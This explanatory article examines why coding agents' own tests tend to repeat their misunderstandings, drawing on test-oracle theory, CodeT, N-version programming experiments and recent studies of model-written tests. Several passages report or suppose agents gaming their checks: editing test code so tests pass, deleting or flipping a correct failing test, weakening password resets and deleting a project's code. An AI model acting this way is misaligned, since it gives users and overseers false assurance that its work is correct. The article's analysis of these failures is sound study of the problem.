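# Why AI coding agents' own tests miss their misunderstandings, and why agents delete tests when refactoring

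## What a test checks, and how a coding agent uses one

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads and edits a codebase, runs commands, sees the results and decides when the task is done. Programmers give it requests in ordinary English, and it checks much of its work by running tests, which are short programs that run the main program's code and compare its results with the expected ones. Often the agent has just written those tests itself. This is fast, but it has two weaknesses. An agent that misunderstands a request can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. An agent that can edit the test files can also remove a test that its code fails. Removed tests are a particular concern during refactoring, which changes the structure of code but keeps its behaviour the same, because some tests have to change too.

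### Unit tests, suites and builds

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function, separately from the rest. It supplies an input, calls the function and compares the result with an expected answer. *Anatomy of a test*, a page in the manual for the Python testing tool pytest, calls these steps arrange, act and assert, and adds a fourth, cleanup. Google's *Testing Overview* describes just two steps, passing an input to the system and verifying the output.

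Suppose an online shop has the rule "refunds within 30 days of delivery", and a function in its software takes an order and a return date and outputs yes or no. A test of that function could create an order bought on 1 March and delivered on 8 March, run the function with a return date of 20 March, and check that the output is yes. If the output is no, the test fails, and whoever ran it knows where to look.

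A program's tests make up its test suite. In *Self Testing Code*, the software engineer Martin Fowler describes a suite as a bug detector that programmers build alongside the product and run at least several times a day. When a test fails, the cause is probably something they changed recently. Teams catch regressions this way. A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it.

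Under continuous integration, code must pass the test suite to join the shared codebase. Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) defines it as a practice in which every team member merges changes into the shared version at least daily, and an automated build, including tests, verifies each merge. Programmers call the build green if every test passes. Fowler writes that "99.9% green is still red", so one failing test is enough to make the build red.

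Fowler also suggests judging a test suite by imagining an imp that can comment out lines of the product code or reverse its conditions, but cannot change the tests. If the suite is sound, the imp can't do any damage without making at least one test fail. Human programmers don't have the imp's restriction. In Fowler's worked example, he spends about an hour adding a rule about moon phases to a potion maker's software, changing the product code and adding or changing some tests. He regards this work on the tests as part of any programming task. A flat ban on editing tests would therefore rule out a good deal of legitimate work.

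### Where the expected answer comes from

The refund test is useful only if "yes" is the correct answer. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 papers, divides a unit test into a prefix, which brings the code into a certain state, and an oracle, which asserts what should be true in that state. One example in the review builds a range of numbers that counts down by one from 2 and stops before −2, and asserts that the result is 2, 1, 0, −1. If whoever wrote the test had mistakenly included −2 in the expected list, the test would fail correct code even though its prefix was still right.

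More generally, an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer that a test compares with the program's output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard treatment, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Researchers have spent decades automating the other half of testing, the choice of inputs, and have made large advances. As Barr and colleagues point out, those advances don't give a tester the expected output.

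Their definitions are useful for saying exactly what can go wrong. A test oracle *D* takes a sequence of test activities *a* (do something to the program, observe the response) and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. *D* is a partial function, so for some sequences it may return nothing. Alongside it they define a ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that covers every sequence and is always right. Then:

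- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

Nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases, so testers use substitutes. Barr and colleagues sort 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of substitute. In the largest group (317), the answers come from a formal specification. In another 245, they are derived from other sources, such as documentation or a previous version of the program. Another 76 cover checks for faults that are obvious in any program, such as a crash, and 56 cover testing without an automatic oracle.

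Most of these are little help with the refund rule. A function that wrongly answers "no" still runs without crashing. A previous version is useful only if it already applied the rule correctly. A formal specification would settle the matter, but Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners "do not often write specifications at all, let alone a formal one". That leaves a person who knows what the shop means by its rule. Barr and colleagues name the human, with informal expectations and knowledge of the domain, as the final source when the other techniques fall short.

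One shortcut is to run the program and record its behavior as the expected result. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) calls this a regression oracle and notes that established test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop typically produce this kind. It assumes that the current version is right, so it can detect when a later version behaves differently but can't find a fault that is already present.

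One of the real bugs in their study is in the Java library jsoup. According to a comment above the code, it makes a deep copy of a list of permitted items, meaning a fully independent one. The code actually reuses parts of the original, so later changes to the original can also change the copy. A regression oracle would record this behavior as the expected result. The correct assertion, that changing the original must not change the copy, follows from the comment and from what a copy is for. A language model can read the comment, and Bodicoat and colleagues see this as a chance to generate oracles that reflect what the developer intended. But the model can also get that intention wrong, an error EvoSuite could never make.

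### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The software around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request into a prompt and queries the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as running a command or editing a file, or a message to the user. The harness carries out each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool, for instance to say that it has added a file. The message can also be a question, so an agent unsure about a rule can ask the user.

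Nothing in that loop requires a test to pass, or even to exist. In practice agents do test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* counts verification as one of three phases, after gathering context and taking action, and says that the phases blend together. For the refund rule, a typical run would go like this:

1. The agent reads the request and searches the codebase for the files that deal with orders.
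2. It edits those files and writes the refund function.
3. It writes tests for the function, choosing some orders and return dates and an expected answer for each.
4. It runs the suite and reads the output.
5. If a test is red, it changes something and runs the suite again.
6. When the suite is green, it tells the user that the work is done.

The agent controls its own check at two points. One is step 3, where it chooses the expected answers. When the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, the oracle is its own understanding of the request. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* describes a final check in a fresh context, so that the assumptions behind the code do not affect the verdict.

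The other is step 5, where "changes something" can mean changing the code or the test. Claude Code can access all the files in the project directory, which normally include the tests. According to Anthropic, its permission settings depend on the kind of action and how risky it is. In recent versions, an interactive session starts in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes risky actions as things such as reaching beyond the task's scope or touching unknown infrastructure, and an edit to a test file inside the project does not obviously qualify. A stricter mode asks the user before every edit, but *Best practices* says that by about the tenth approval people are just clicking through.

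These two points matter because of how the agent decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude "stops when the work looks done", and if it has a check it can run, it keeps going until the check passes. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes what the user then receives as something the agent "believes works". The user can still inspect the result by hand, but a user who relies on the passing tests is depending on the agent for both the work and the reason to trust it.

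### Three versions of one rule

In a request like the shop's, the intended behaviour, the specification and the agent's reading of the specification can differ from one another. The intended behaviour is what the person who made the request wants the program to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification is the written statement of that behaviour, here the single phrase "refunds within 30 days of delivery".

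The specification doesn't say whether a return on the thirtieth day counts, or whether the return is dated from when the customer posts the parcel or when the warehouse opens it. The shop presumably has answers, or would find some if a customer complained, but an agent has to guess or ask. Anthropic's guide says "Claude can infer intent, but it can't read your mind", and warns that an agent that goes straight to coding may solve the wrong problem.

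A misreading is a wrong belief about the intended behaviour, while a slip is a mistake in carrying out a correct belief. An agent makes a slip if it understands that the thirty days run from delivery and include the thirtieth day, but types "less than 30" instead of "at most 30". If it also writes a test for a return on day 30, it will correctly expect the code to accept the return, and the test will fail. An agent's own tests can catch slips like this, provided one of them uses an input that exposes the mistake.

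Now suppose that the agent takes the thirty days to run from purchase. A customer buys on 1 March, receives the order on 8 March and returns it on 5 April. That is 28 days after delivery, so the shop owes a refund. It is also 35 days after purchase. In Python, the agent's function and its test might look like this:

```python
def refund_allowed(order, returned_on):
    return (returned_on - order.purchased_on).days <= 30

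def test_refuses_late_return():
    order = Order(purchased_on=date(2026, 3, 1),
                  delivered_on=date(2026, 3, 8))
    assert refund_allowed(order, date(2026, 4, 5)) == False
```

The function subtracts the purchase date from the return date, gets 35 days, and refuses the refund. The test checks that the refund is refused, so it passes. The rest of the suite passes too, and the agent reports that the refund rule is in place.

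The code does exactly what the agent meant it to do, and the test checks that competently. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, `False` makes the oracle both unsound and incomplete, because it accepts a refusal that the ground truth rejects and would reject the refund that the ground truth requires. If a programmer later corrected the function to count from delivery, this test would fail and the correction would look like the bug. The earlier test does not expose the mistake either, because its return date, 20 March, is 12 days after delivery and 19 after purchase. That is inside the window on both readings, so the test passes whichever one the agent has adopted. A test can expose the mistake only if its return falls between the two deadlines and its expected answer comes from someone who understands the rule correctly.

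Suppose a colleague had written such a test before the agent started, with the same three dates and `True` as the expected answer. The agent's function would fail it at step 4. The agent might then reread the rule and fix the function. It might also delete the test or change `True` to `False`, in which case the suite would pass and the shop would still make the same wrong refusals.

These two failures differ. In the first, the agent misread the rule and wrote a wrong test, so the suite never contained the right answer. In the second, the agent deleted a correct test, which it could do even if it understood the rule, because its code failed the test. A reviewer can find the deletion in the project's version history, but a test that was wrong from the start looks like any other new test.

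## The case for letting agents test their own work

Programmers who want agents to test their own work generally accept that some of the tests will be wrong, but they consider this better than code that nobody has run. Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django, makes this case in an online guide to working with coding agents. If code has never been executed, he writes in *First run the tests* (2026), "it's pure luck if it actually works".

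### Running the code

A chatbot can write a function that calls a nonexistent library method, and nobody finds out until someone runs it. An agent can run the function itself and see the error. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* calls this ability the defining characteristic of a coding agent. Anthropic describes a check that Claude can run as "the difference between a session you watch and one you walk away from", and OpenAI's *Prompting* tells users that Codex produces better output when it can verify its work.

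Claude Code users can also require tests to pass before the agent stops. A script called a Stop hook runs the tests whenever the agent tries to end its turn, and makes it keep working if any fail. But Claude Code ends the turn anyway after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row.

Programmers used to have a decent excuse for skipping tests, because someone had to write them and then rewrite them as the code changed. Willison thinks that excuse is gone now that an agent can do this in a few minutes. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), he calls tests "effectively free". He says he has always found it tedious to write tests before code, but doesn't care if an agent wastes a few minutes on a test that doesn't work. Agents reduce the effort of writing tests, but someone still has to find out whether the tests check the right thing.

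Agents also learn about a project from its existing tests. If a user asks Claude Code about an existing feature, it will probably find and read the relevant tests. Willison therefore starts each session on an existing project by telling the agent to run the tests. The agent has to work out how to run them, which makes it likely to run them again after its own changes, and the number of tests gives it a rough idea of the project's size. Most agents will then extend the suite unprompted and copy its patterns, according to Willison's *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025).

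This could help with misreadings as well as slips. Suppose the shop already had tests for exchanges that counted the days from delivery. An agent that read them before writing the refund function might well count from delivery too. But it would be learning the rule from whoever wrote the exchange tests, and its own new tests would have added nothing to its understanding.

Willison writes that "just because code passes tests doesn't mean it works as intended," and gives the example of a server that crashes on startup although every test passes. He tells his agents to start the server and send it requests, which often reveals bugs the tests missed. He also wants to see a feature working himself before he releases it.

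One of Willison's projects shows how an agent can write tests without supplying the expected answers itself. He wanted to add file uploads to his Datasette software, so he told Claude to build a test suite that existing web frameworks, including Django, would all pass, and then to write the new feature against that suite. Willison compares this to reverse-engineering a standard from six implementations. The expected answers came from programs that already worked, so a misreading by Claude would probably have made a test fail on at least one of them. The shop doesn't have a similar set of existing programs to check its refund rule against.

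### Where the tests pay off

Andrew Ng, who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that agents should test their work because they are unreliable. His *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together* (2025) lists some failures his teams have seen. Agents introduced infrastructure bugs that took people weeks to find. To simplify development, one agent made password resets easier, which opened a security hole in a live system. Another deleted all of a project's code, which was backed up, and another changed test code to make the tests easier to pass.

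Ng's remedy is agentic testing, his term for asking AI to write tests and check the code against them. He rarely asks for extensive tests of front-end code, such as the layout of a web page, because a person can see that the page looks wrong and tell the agent to fix it. Back-end bugs are harder to find, and he mentions one that corrupted a database record only in certain rare cases. He considers testing most important for components deep in a system, because a bug there may surface weeks or months later in something other people have built on top of them.

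The refund function is back-end code of this kind. If the agent counts the refund period from purchase, every page of the shop looks normal, and the only people affected are customers who return something between the two deadlines. Ng has good reason to want tests there, but a person is also least likely to notice a wrong expected answer in those tests, so his advice is safest when someone who knows the rule reads them.

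### Writing the test first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a test before the code it checks, runs it to see it fail (red), and then writes code until it passes (green). Many programmers then tidy the code as a third step. Willison's *Red/green TDD* recommends asking for TDD in the prompt, and explains that a test which passes before the feature exists can't confirm that the feature works. At the Pragmatic Summit, Willison said that the chances of getting working code "go up so much" when agents write the test first. Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) reports that participants at an industry retreat considered TDD "the strongest form of prompt engineering".

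Watching a test fail doesn't guard against a misreading, though. The mistaken refund test from the earlier example would fail before the refund function existed and pass once the function counted from the purchase date.

Much depends on who is watching. Birgitta Böckeler, in *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), an article for the consultancy Thoughtworks on Fowler's site, describes three ways of combining TDD with an agent:

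- A person writes the tests, either in code or as scenarios in ordinary language, and the agent writes code that passes them.
- The agent writes a failing test, a person checks that it tests the wanted behaviour, and then the agent writes the code.
- The agent writes the failing tests and the code, and checks the results, all inside its own loop.

Böckeler says that leaving everything to the agent is by far the most common approach, and she ran a small experiment to see whether TDD makes any difference when people work this way. She had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build three pieces of business software: a checker for medical appointment codes, a program that turns raw data into a report, and a loyalty-points system. Only some runs included TDD instructions, but in every run Sonnet had to write tests that ran at least 80% of the code. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing how Sonnet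 had produced them.

She found no clear difference, and any pattern went slightly against TDD. On the appointment and report tasks, the solutions written without TDD usually ranked higher. After she strengthened the instructions, one TDD solution came first, but another run with the same prompt came last. On the loyalty system, the solutions written without TDD took both the best and the worst places. She also compared mutation scores, which measure the share of small faults, deliberately added to the code, that the tests catch. These didn't favour TDD either. The TDD runs used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Many of those tokens were cheap rereadings of earlier text, so the difference in money was probably smaller.

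Opus suggested an explanation after reading the session records. Without TDD, the agent designed the whole program before writing any of it. With TDD, it made small decisions one at a time, rarely revisited them, and didn't build behaviour it hadn't thought to test.

Some of the tests were also poor in ways that writing them first was supposed to prevent. A few got their "expected" answer by running the program's own code again, so they compared the program with itself. One TDD solution to the report task added staff headcounts into a dollar total, and according to Opus, one of its tests treated the mistake as correct. Böckeler observes that a failing test proves something only if somebody checks why it failed. She has stopped telling agents to write tests first, but she still wants a solid test suite to catch regressions and uses mutation testing to judge its quality.

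Böckeler herself says this evidence is thin. The experiment had only six solutions without TDD and ten with it, all for fairly small new programs, and a model decided what counted as quality. Still, Willison offers only his own experience for the opposite claim, so the experiment is a reason to doubt that writing tests before code matters much when no person is involved. It doesn't address his more basic claim that agents should test, because every agent in it wrote tests.

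*Where TDD helps me in the agent loop*, another programmer's reply to Böckeler, may explain why people's experiences differ. The programmer finds TDD most useful for problems they can't define clearly in advance. They stay close to the agent at the start and look at each early test, because those tests expose assumptions that were hard to see in the brief. With the refund rule, a person reading the first few tests might notice one that expects a return 28 days after delivery to be refused.

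### Many programs and many tests

If nobody is going to read the tests, the agent's model can at least produce a great many of them and look for agreement. Researchers at Microsoft tried this before today's coding agents existed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a language model write many programs for the same problem, then used the model's own tests to choose one. The method has five steps:

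1. Sample many programs from the model. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the researchers sampled 100 per problem.
2. Give the same model the problem with the function left empty, and ask for tests. The researchers kept up to 500 per problem.
3. Run every program on every test.
4. Group together the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Score each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, and pick any program from the group with the highest score.

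A group's score is *f(S)* = |*Sₓ*| × |*Sᵧ*|, where *Sₓ* is the set of programs in the group and *Sᵧ* is the set of tests they pass. In practice, the researchers used the square root of the number of programs because they thought passing more tests should count for more than having more programs that behave alike.

The method assumes that the model produces its programs and tests independently of each other. It also assumes that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so two of them will rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. These assumptions hold well for scattered slips, but not when the programs and tests share a misreading of the task.

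Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 20 tests for the refund rule, and every program fails five of the tests because those tests contain stray mistakes. In the first case, the model reads the rule correctly but makes slips. Six programs are right and pass the other 15 tests. Each of the remaining four has a different slip and is in a group by itself, and the best of them passes 14 tests.

Now suppose the model usually counts the 30 days from purchase. Seven programs count from purchase and three from delivery. Of the 15 tests without stray mistakes, five use return dates on which both readings agree, so all the programs pass them. The other 10 use dates between the two deadlines. Seven of these tests expect a refusal and three expect a refund. The seven wrong programs therefore pass 5 + 7 = 12 tests, and the three correct ones pass 5 + 3 = 8.

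| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Programs × tests | √programs × tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips: right programs | 6 | 15 | 90 | 36.7 |
| Scattered slips: best lone wrong program | 1 | 14 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Common misreading: count from purchase | 7 | 12 | 84 | 31.7 |
| Common misreading: count from delivery | 3 | 8 | 24 | 13.9 |

When the model's mistakes are scattered, the correct programs score well above the wrong ones, even though a quarter of the tests are faulty. A common misreading puts the wrong programs ahead by a similar margin. More samples wouldn't help, because the model would keep making the same misreading about as often.

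The results from Chen and colleagues show both patterns. With the strongest model they tried, a single program was right on 47.0% of the HumanEval problems, and the program that CodeT chose was right on 65.8%. One problem asked for a function that removes vowels from a text. For that problem, 41 programs did not handle capital letters and passed 147 tests, while 31 correct programs passed 170. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests would have chosen the wrong group, by 6,027 to 5,270. Taking the square root of the number of programs first made the correct group win, by about 947 to 941.

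Another task was to find the smallest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. Sixteen programs based on a misunderstanding of the task passed 102 tests and seven correct ones passed 96, so CodeT chose a wrong program. Chen and colleagues looked at 53 problems where one of their weaker models had written a correct program but CodeT hadn't ranked it first. They attributed about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, rare cases that the tests didn't cover and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem. They called a test "toxic" if at least one generated program passed it but the reference solution failed it.

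One correct example from outside could help more than hundreds of tests the model wrote itself. On a set of hard competition problems, the success rate was 1.0% when the model saw one correct example in the prompt. Using CodeT to choose among the model's programs raised this to 3.2%. Discarding every program that failed the example, without CodeT, raised it to 9.9%. Applying CodeT to the remaining programs lowered it slightly, to 9.6%, which the researchers blame on poor generated tests. On easier problems, CodeT still helped after this filtering.

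The models in these experiments are long out of date, but researchers still compare new methods with CodeT. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) does so, but cuts the number of test samples from 100 to 20 on a benchmark with longer problems because generating them takes so much compute. An ordinary coding agent usually writes only one program and one test suite, so if that program is wrong, the agent has no correct one to choose.

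An agent's own tests can catch crashes and many slips, whatever their measured effect on success rates. If the refund function crashes on an order that has no delivery date because it hasn't arrived yet, a test with such an order will expose the problem whether or not the agent understands the thirty-day rule. Running the program also lets the agent correct false beliefs about the code, for example that the shop's database stores dates as dates when it stores them as text. But the agent can't learn this way that the shop counts the thirty days from delivery, unless someone who knew the rule included it in something the agent runs.

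## The case that an agent's tests repeat its misunderstandings

Critics of self-testing accept that an agent's tests catch crashes and many slips. They object that the agent's code and its tests can contain the same mistake, in which case the test passes. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

### Two routes to a shared error

An agent's code and test can share an error that began as a misreading. An agent that wrongly counts the shop's thirty-day refund period from purchase will do so in both the refund function and the test, whichever it writes first.

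A test can also repeat a mistake that started in the code. In the earlier example, the agent accidentally typed "less than 30" instead of "at most 30". A test for day 30 catches this if the agent works out the expected answer from the rule. If the agent instead reads the function to see what happens on day 30, it will find a refusal and write a test that expects one. The code and the test are then both wrong, even though the agent never misunderstood the rule.

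This second route is worse in one respect, because slips are the mistakes that an agent's own tests are otherwise good at finding. But it is easier to prevent, since someone could hide the code from the model while it writes the tests. Hiding the code wouldn't help with a misreading, because the model could misread the request again.

### Programs that fail together

The worry about shared errors is older than language models. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification and a voter picks the majority output. Some engineers suggested using the idea for testing too, because working out the right output for thousands of inputs takes a lot of work. They would run two versions and treat any output on which both agreed as correct. This works only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake, and checking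 an agent's code with its own tests depends on the same condition.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the specification of a simple anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each got 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single set might have filtered out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

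Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

Some programs will fail on the same input by coincidence, so Knight and Leveson worked out how often that should happen. If program *i* fails on a fraction *pᵢ* of inputs, and the programs fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

*P₀* = (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *p₂₇*)

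The chance that exactly one fails is

*P₁* = *P₀* × [*p₁*/(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*/(1 − *p₂*) + … + *p₂₇*/(1 − *p₂₇*)]

and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. With the failure rates that the students' programs actually had, this comes to about 127 inputs in the million, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The real number was 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence.

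Some of the common mistakes are easy to recognise. One part of the program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is zero if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at the limited precision they had to use.

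Knight and Leveson attributed these two mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They didn't think any of the common faults came from an ambiguous specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. A misreading of "refunds within 30 days of delivery" is a bit different, because that specification leaves something out. But if people working separately from a careful specification make the same mistakes this often, an agent that writes both code and tests from one vague phrase is unlikely to do better.

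### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said the students in the experiment had programmed casually and the testing was inadequate, and they thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said they had rarely found identical faults in their own experiments.

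Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had counted faults in the programs without testing whether the programs failed together. Counting faults doesn't show this, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, John Kelly, had analysed 20 other programs and confirmed their result. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center also saw problems with assuming that programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable.

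Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument about independence. But their claim was limited to one small program written by students, and they never said that a second version was useless. By their figures, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote among three reduced that to about 40. The published rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million if the programs' failures had been independent.

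Knight and Leveson also suggest in the reply that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, the people who construct the test data are likely to make them too. They cite an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. So human programmers who test their own code have this problem too.

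Coding agents seem to have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students, using the same specification. The agents wrote 69 programs, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Shape of Code calculates that if the Pascal programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about six of the million inputs, but they did so on 426. The Rust figures are almost the same, and for Python the count was 424 against an expected 57. As in 1986, combining several versions still improved reliability on average.

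Using different models helps only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, across 224 problems and twelve models, programs from different models fail on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. An agent that tests its own code has even less variety, because the same model writes the code and the tests.

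### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how shared errors affect the value of a passing test. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests and writes 80 right programs and 20 wrong ones. Its tests pass every right program and miss 30% of the wrong ones, whatever the mistake is. Then 80 right programs and 6 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes is right 93% of the time.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 wrong programs come from misreadings that the tests repeat, so all 15 pass. The other five contain slips, and the tests miss 30% of those, or 1.5 on average. In total, 16.5 wrong programs pass along with the 80 right ones. A program that passes is therefore right in 80 of 96.5 cases, or 83%, compared with 80% before any tests are run.

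The obvious response is to write more tests. In general, if there are *r* right programs and *w* wrong ones, *s* of the wrong ones contain a shared error, and each of *k* rounds of tests independently misses a fraction *m* of the rest, then

P(right | pass) = *r* / [*r* + *s* + (*w* − *s*)*mᵏ*]

More rounds shrink the last term, but they don't touch *s*.

| Rounds of tests | Wrong programs that pass, no shared errors | A pass means right | Wrong programs that pass, 15 shared errors | A pass means right |
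|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 93.0% | 16.5 | 82.9% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97.8% | 15.5 | 83.8% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 15.1 | 84.1% |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 15.0 | 84.2% |

At least 15 wrong programs get through, however many tests the agent writes from the same reading. The figures in the no-shared-errors column are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if each new round had an independent chance of catching what the last one missed.

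A real agent would normally try to fix a program that failed its tests. If every fix worked, the user would end up with 94 correct programs out of 100 when the tests share none of the programs' errors, and 83.5 when they share 15.

The calculation depends on *s*, and 15 out of 20 is only an example. With 2 shared errors instead of 15, code that passed a single round of tests would be correct about 92% of the time, barely less often than with no shared errors. Someone who thinks agents rarely misread requests could therefore accept the calculation and still be happy with self-testing. But *s* also includes any slips that the agent copies from its code into its tests, and researchers have measured that copying.

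### Tests written before and after the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests that a model wrote from a task description with tests it wrote after seeing a faulty program. The study used five fairly small models, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta.

The researchers first needed faulty programs. They took tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval+, MBPP and the harder BigCodeBench, which are standard sets of programming problems with reference solutions and tests. Each model wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept solutions that gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's tests but didn't crash or fail more than half of them. From these they chose the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults in the experiment are wrong answers that are hard to notice.

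Then the models wrote tests under four conditions. In three of them, the model started a fresh session with the task description, the faulty program or both. In the fourth, the researchers imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant by giving the model a conversation that contained the task, the faulty program as the model's own answer, and a user's request for tests. In every condition the model could repair tests that didn't compile, but it couldn't change the expected answers to make the tests pass, as an agent in its usual loop can.

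Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it checks an output on which the faulty program and the reference program differ, whatever answer the test expects. To detect the fault, the test must also fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference. The mistaken refund test from earlier triggers its fault because the return it checks falls between the two deadlines, but it doesn't detect the fault because it expects the refusal.

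Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program. The gap appeared with all five models, as did a similar gap when the model was given both the description and the code in a fresh session.

| Model | Drop when the model also saw the code (percentage points) | Drop when the code was its own earlier answer (percentage points) |
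|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Once a model could see the code, the description made little difference. Tests written from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the code alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with a correct description, the models mostly based their tests on the code.

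Asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and revise its own tests didn't fix this. When the model could see the code, each of these methods still did 13 to 16 points worse on average than a plain request with only the description.

Writing more tests didn't help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when it questioned and revised its tests, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain the gap. It was above 95% in nearly every condition, and conditions with higher coverage didn't reliably detect more faults.

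The triggering rates are better evidence. Tests written from the description detected the most faults, yet they often had the lowest triggering rates. So the tests written with the code in view were often reaching the faulty behaviour but expecting the wrong answer. The researchers are cautious about this conclusion because they didn't check the expected answers directly, but it's hard to see what else would produce this pattern.

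They also tried three kinds of vaguer or more awkwardly worded descriptions of the MBPP tasks, and tests written from these still beat tests written with the code in view by 10.6 to 14.0 points. That result probably doesn't carry over to the refund rule. MBPP consists of basic exercises, and a model that has seen thousands of similar ones can often guess what a vague one means, but having seen them doesn't help it guess when a particular shop starts counting.

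The result is compatible with Böckeler's experiment, in which telling an agent to write tests first brought no clear benefit. Her agent alternated between writing tests and code in one session, so it soon had plenty of its own code in view. In the better condition here, the model writing the tests never saw the code.

The 14% is not an estimate of how often a coding agent's tests catch its mistakes, because the tasks are short and the researchers deliberately picked faults that are hard to catch, leaving out the crashes that tests find most easily. Larger models might do better. The researchers also imitated an agent with only a two-request conversation and no codebase to explore. The comparison between the conditions is more reliable than either percentage, because the faults were the same and only what the model saw of the code changed.

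Even the better tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Some must have missed them because they never used an input that would reveal the fault, and others presumably because the model misread the description the same way again. The study doesn't separate these causes, so it gives a fair idea of the second route and almost none of the first.

### Judging an answer by the code

An earlier study suggested that models infer what code should do from what it does. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. The code and tests came from 24 open-source projects. Some of the code was correct, and some had a small fault that the researchers had planted. The assertion described the intended behaviour in both cases, so a model that understood the intention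 should have accepted it either way.

All four models accepted correct assertions less often when the code was faulty. When the models were shown the whole surrounding class, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on correct assertions fell from 55% to 39%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60% to 47%. Asked why it had rejected one correct assertion, a model wrote that the method should return −2, apparently because the code it was shown returned −2.

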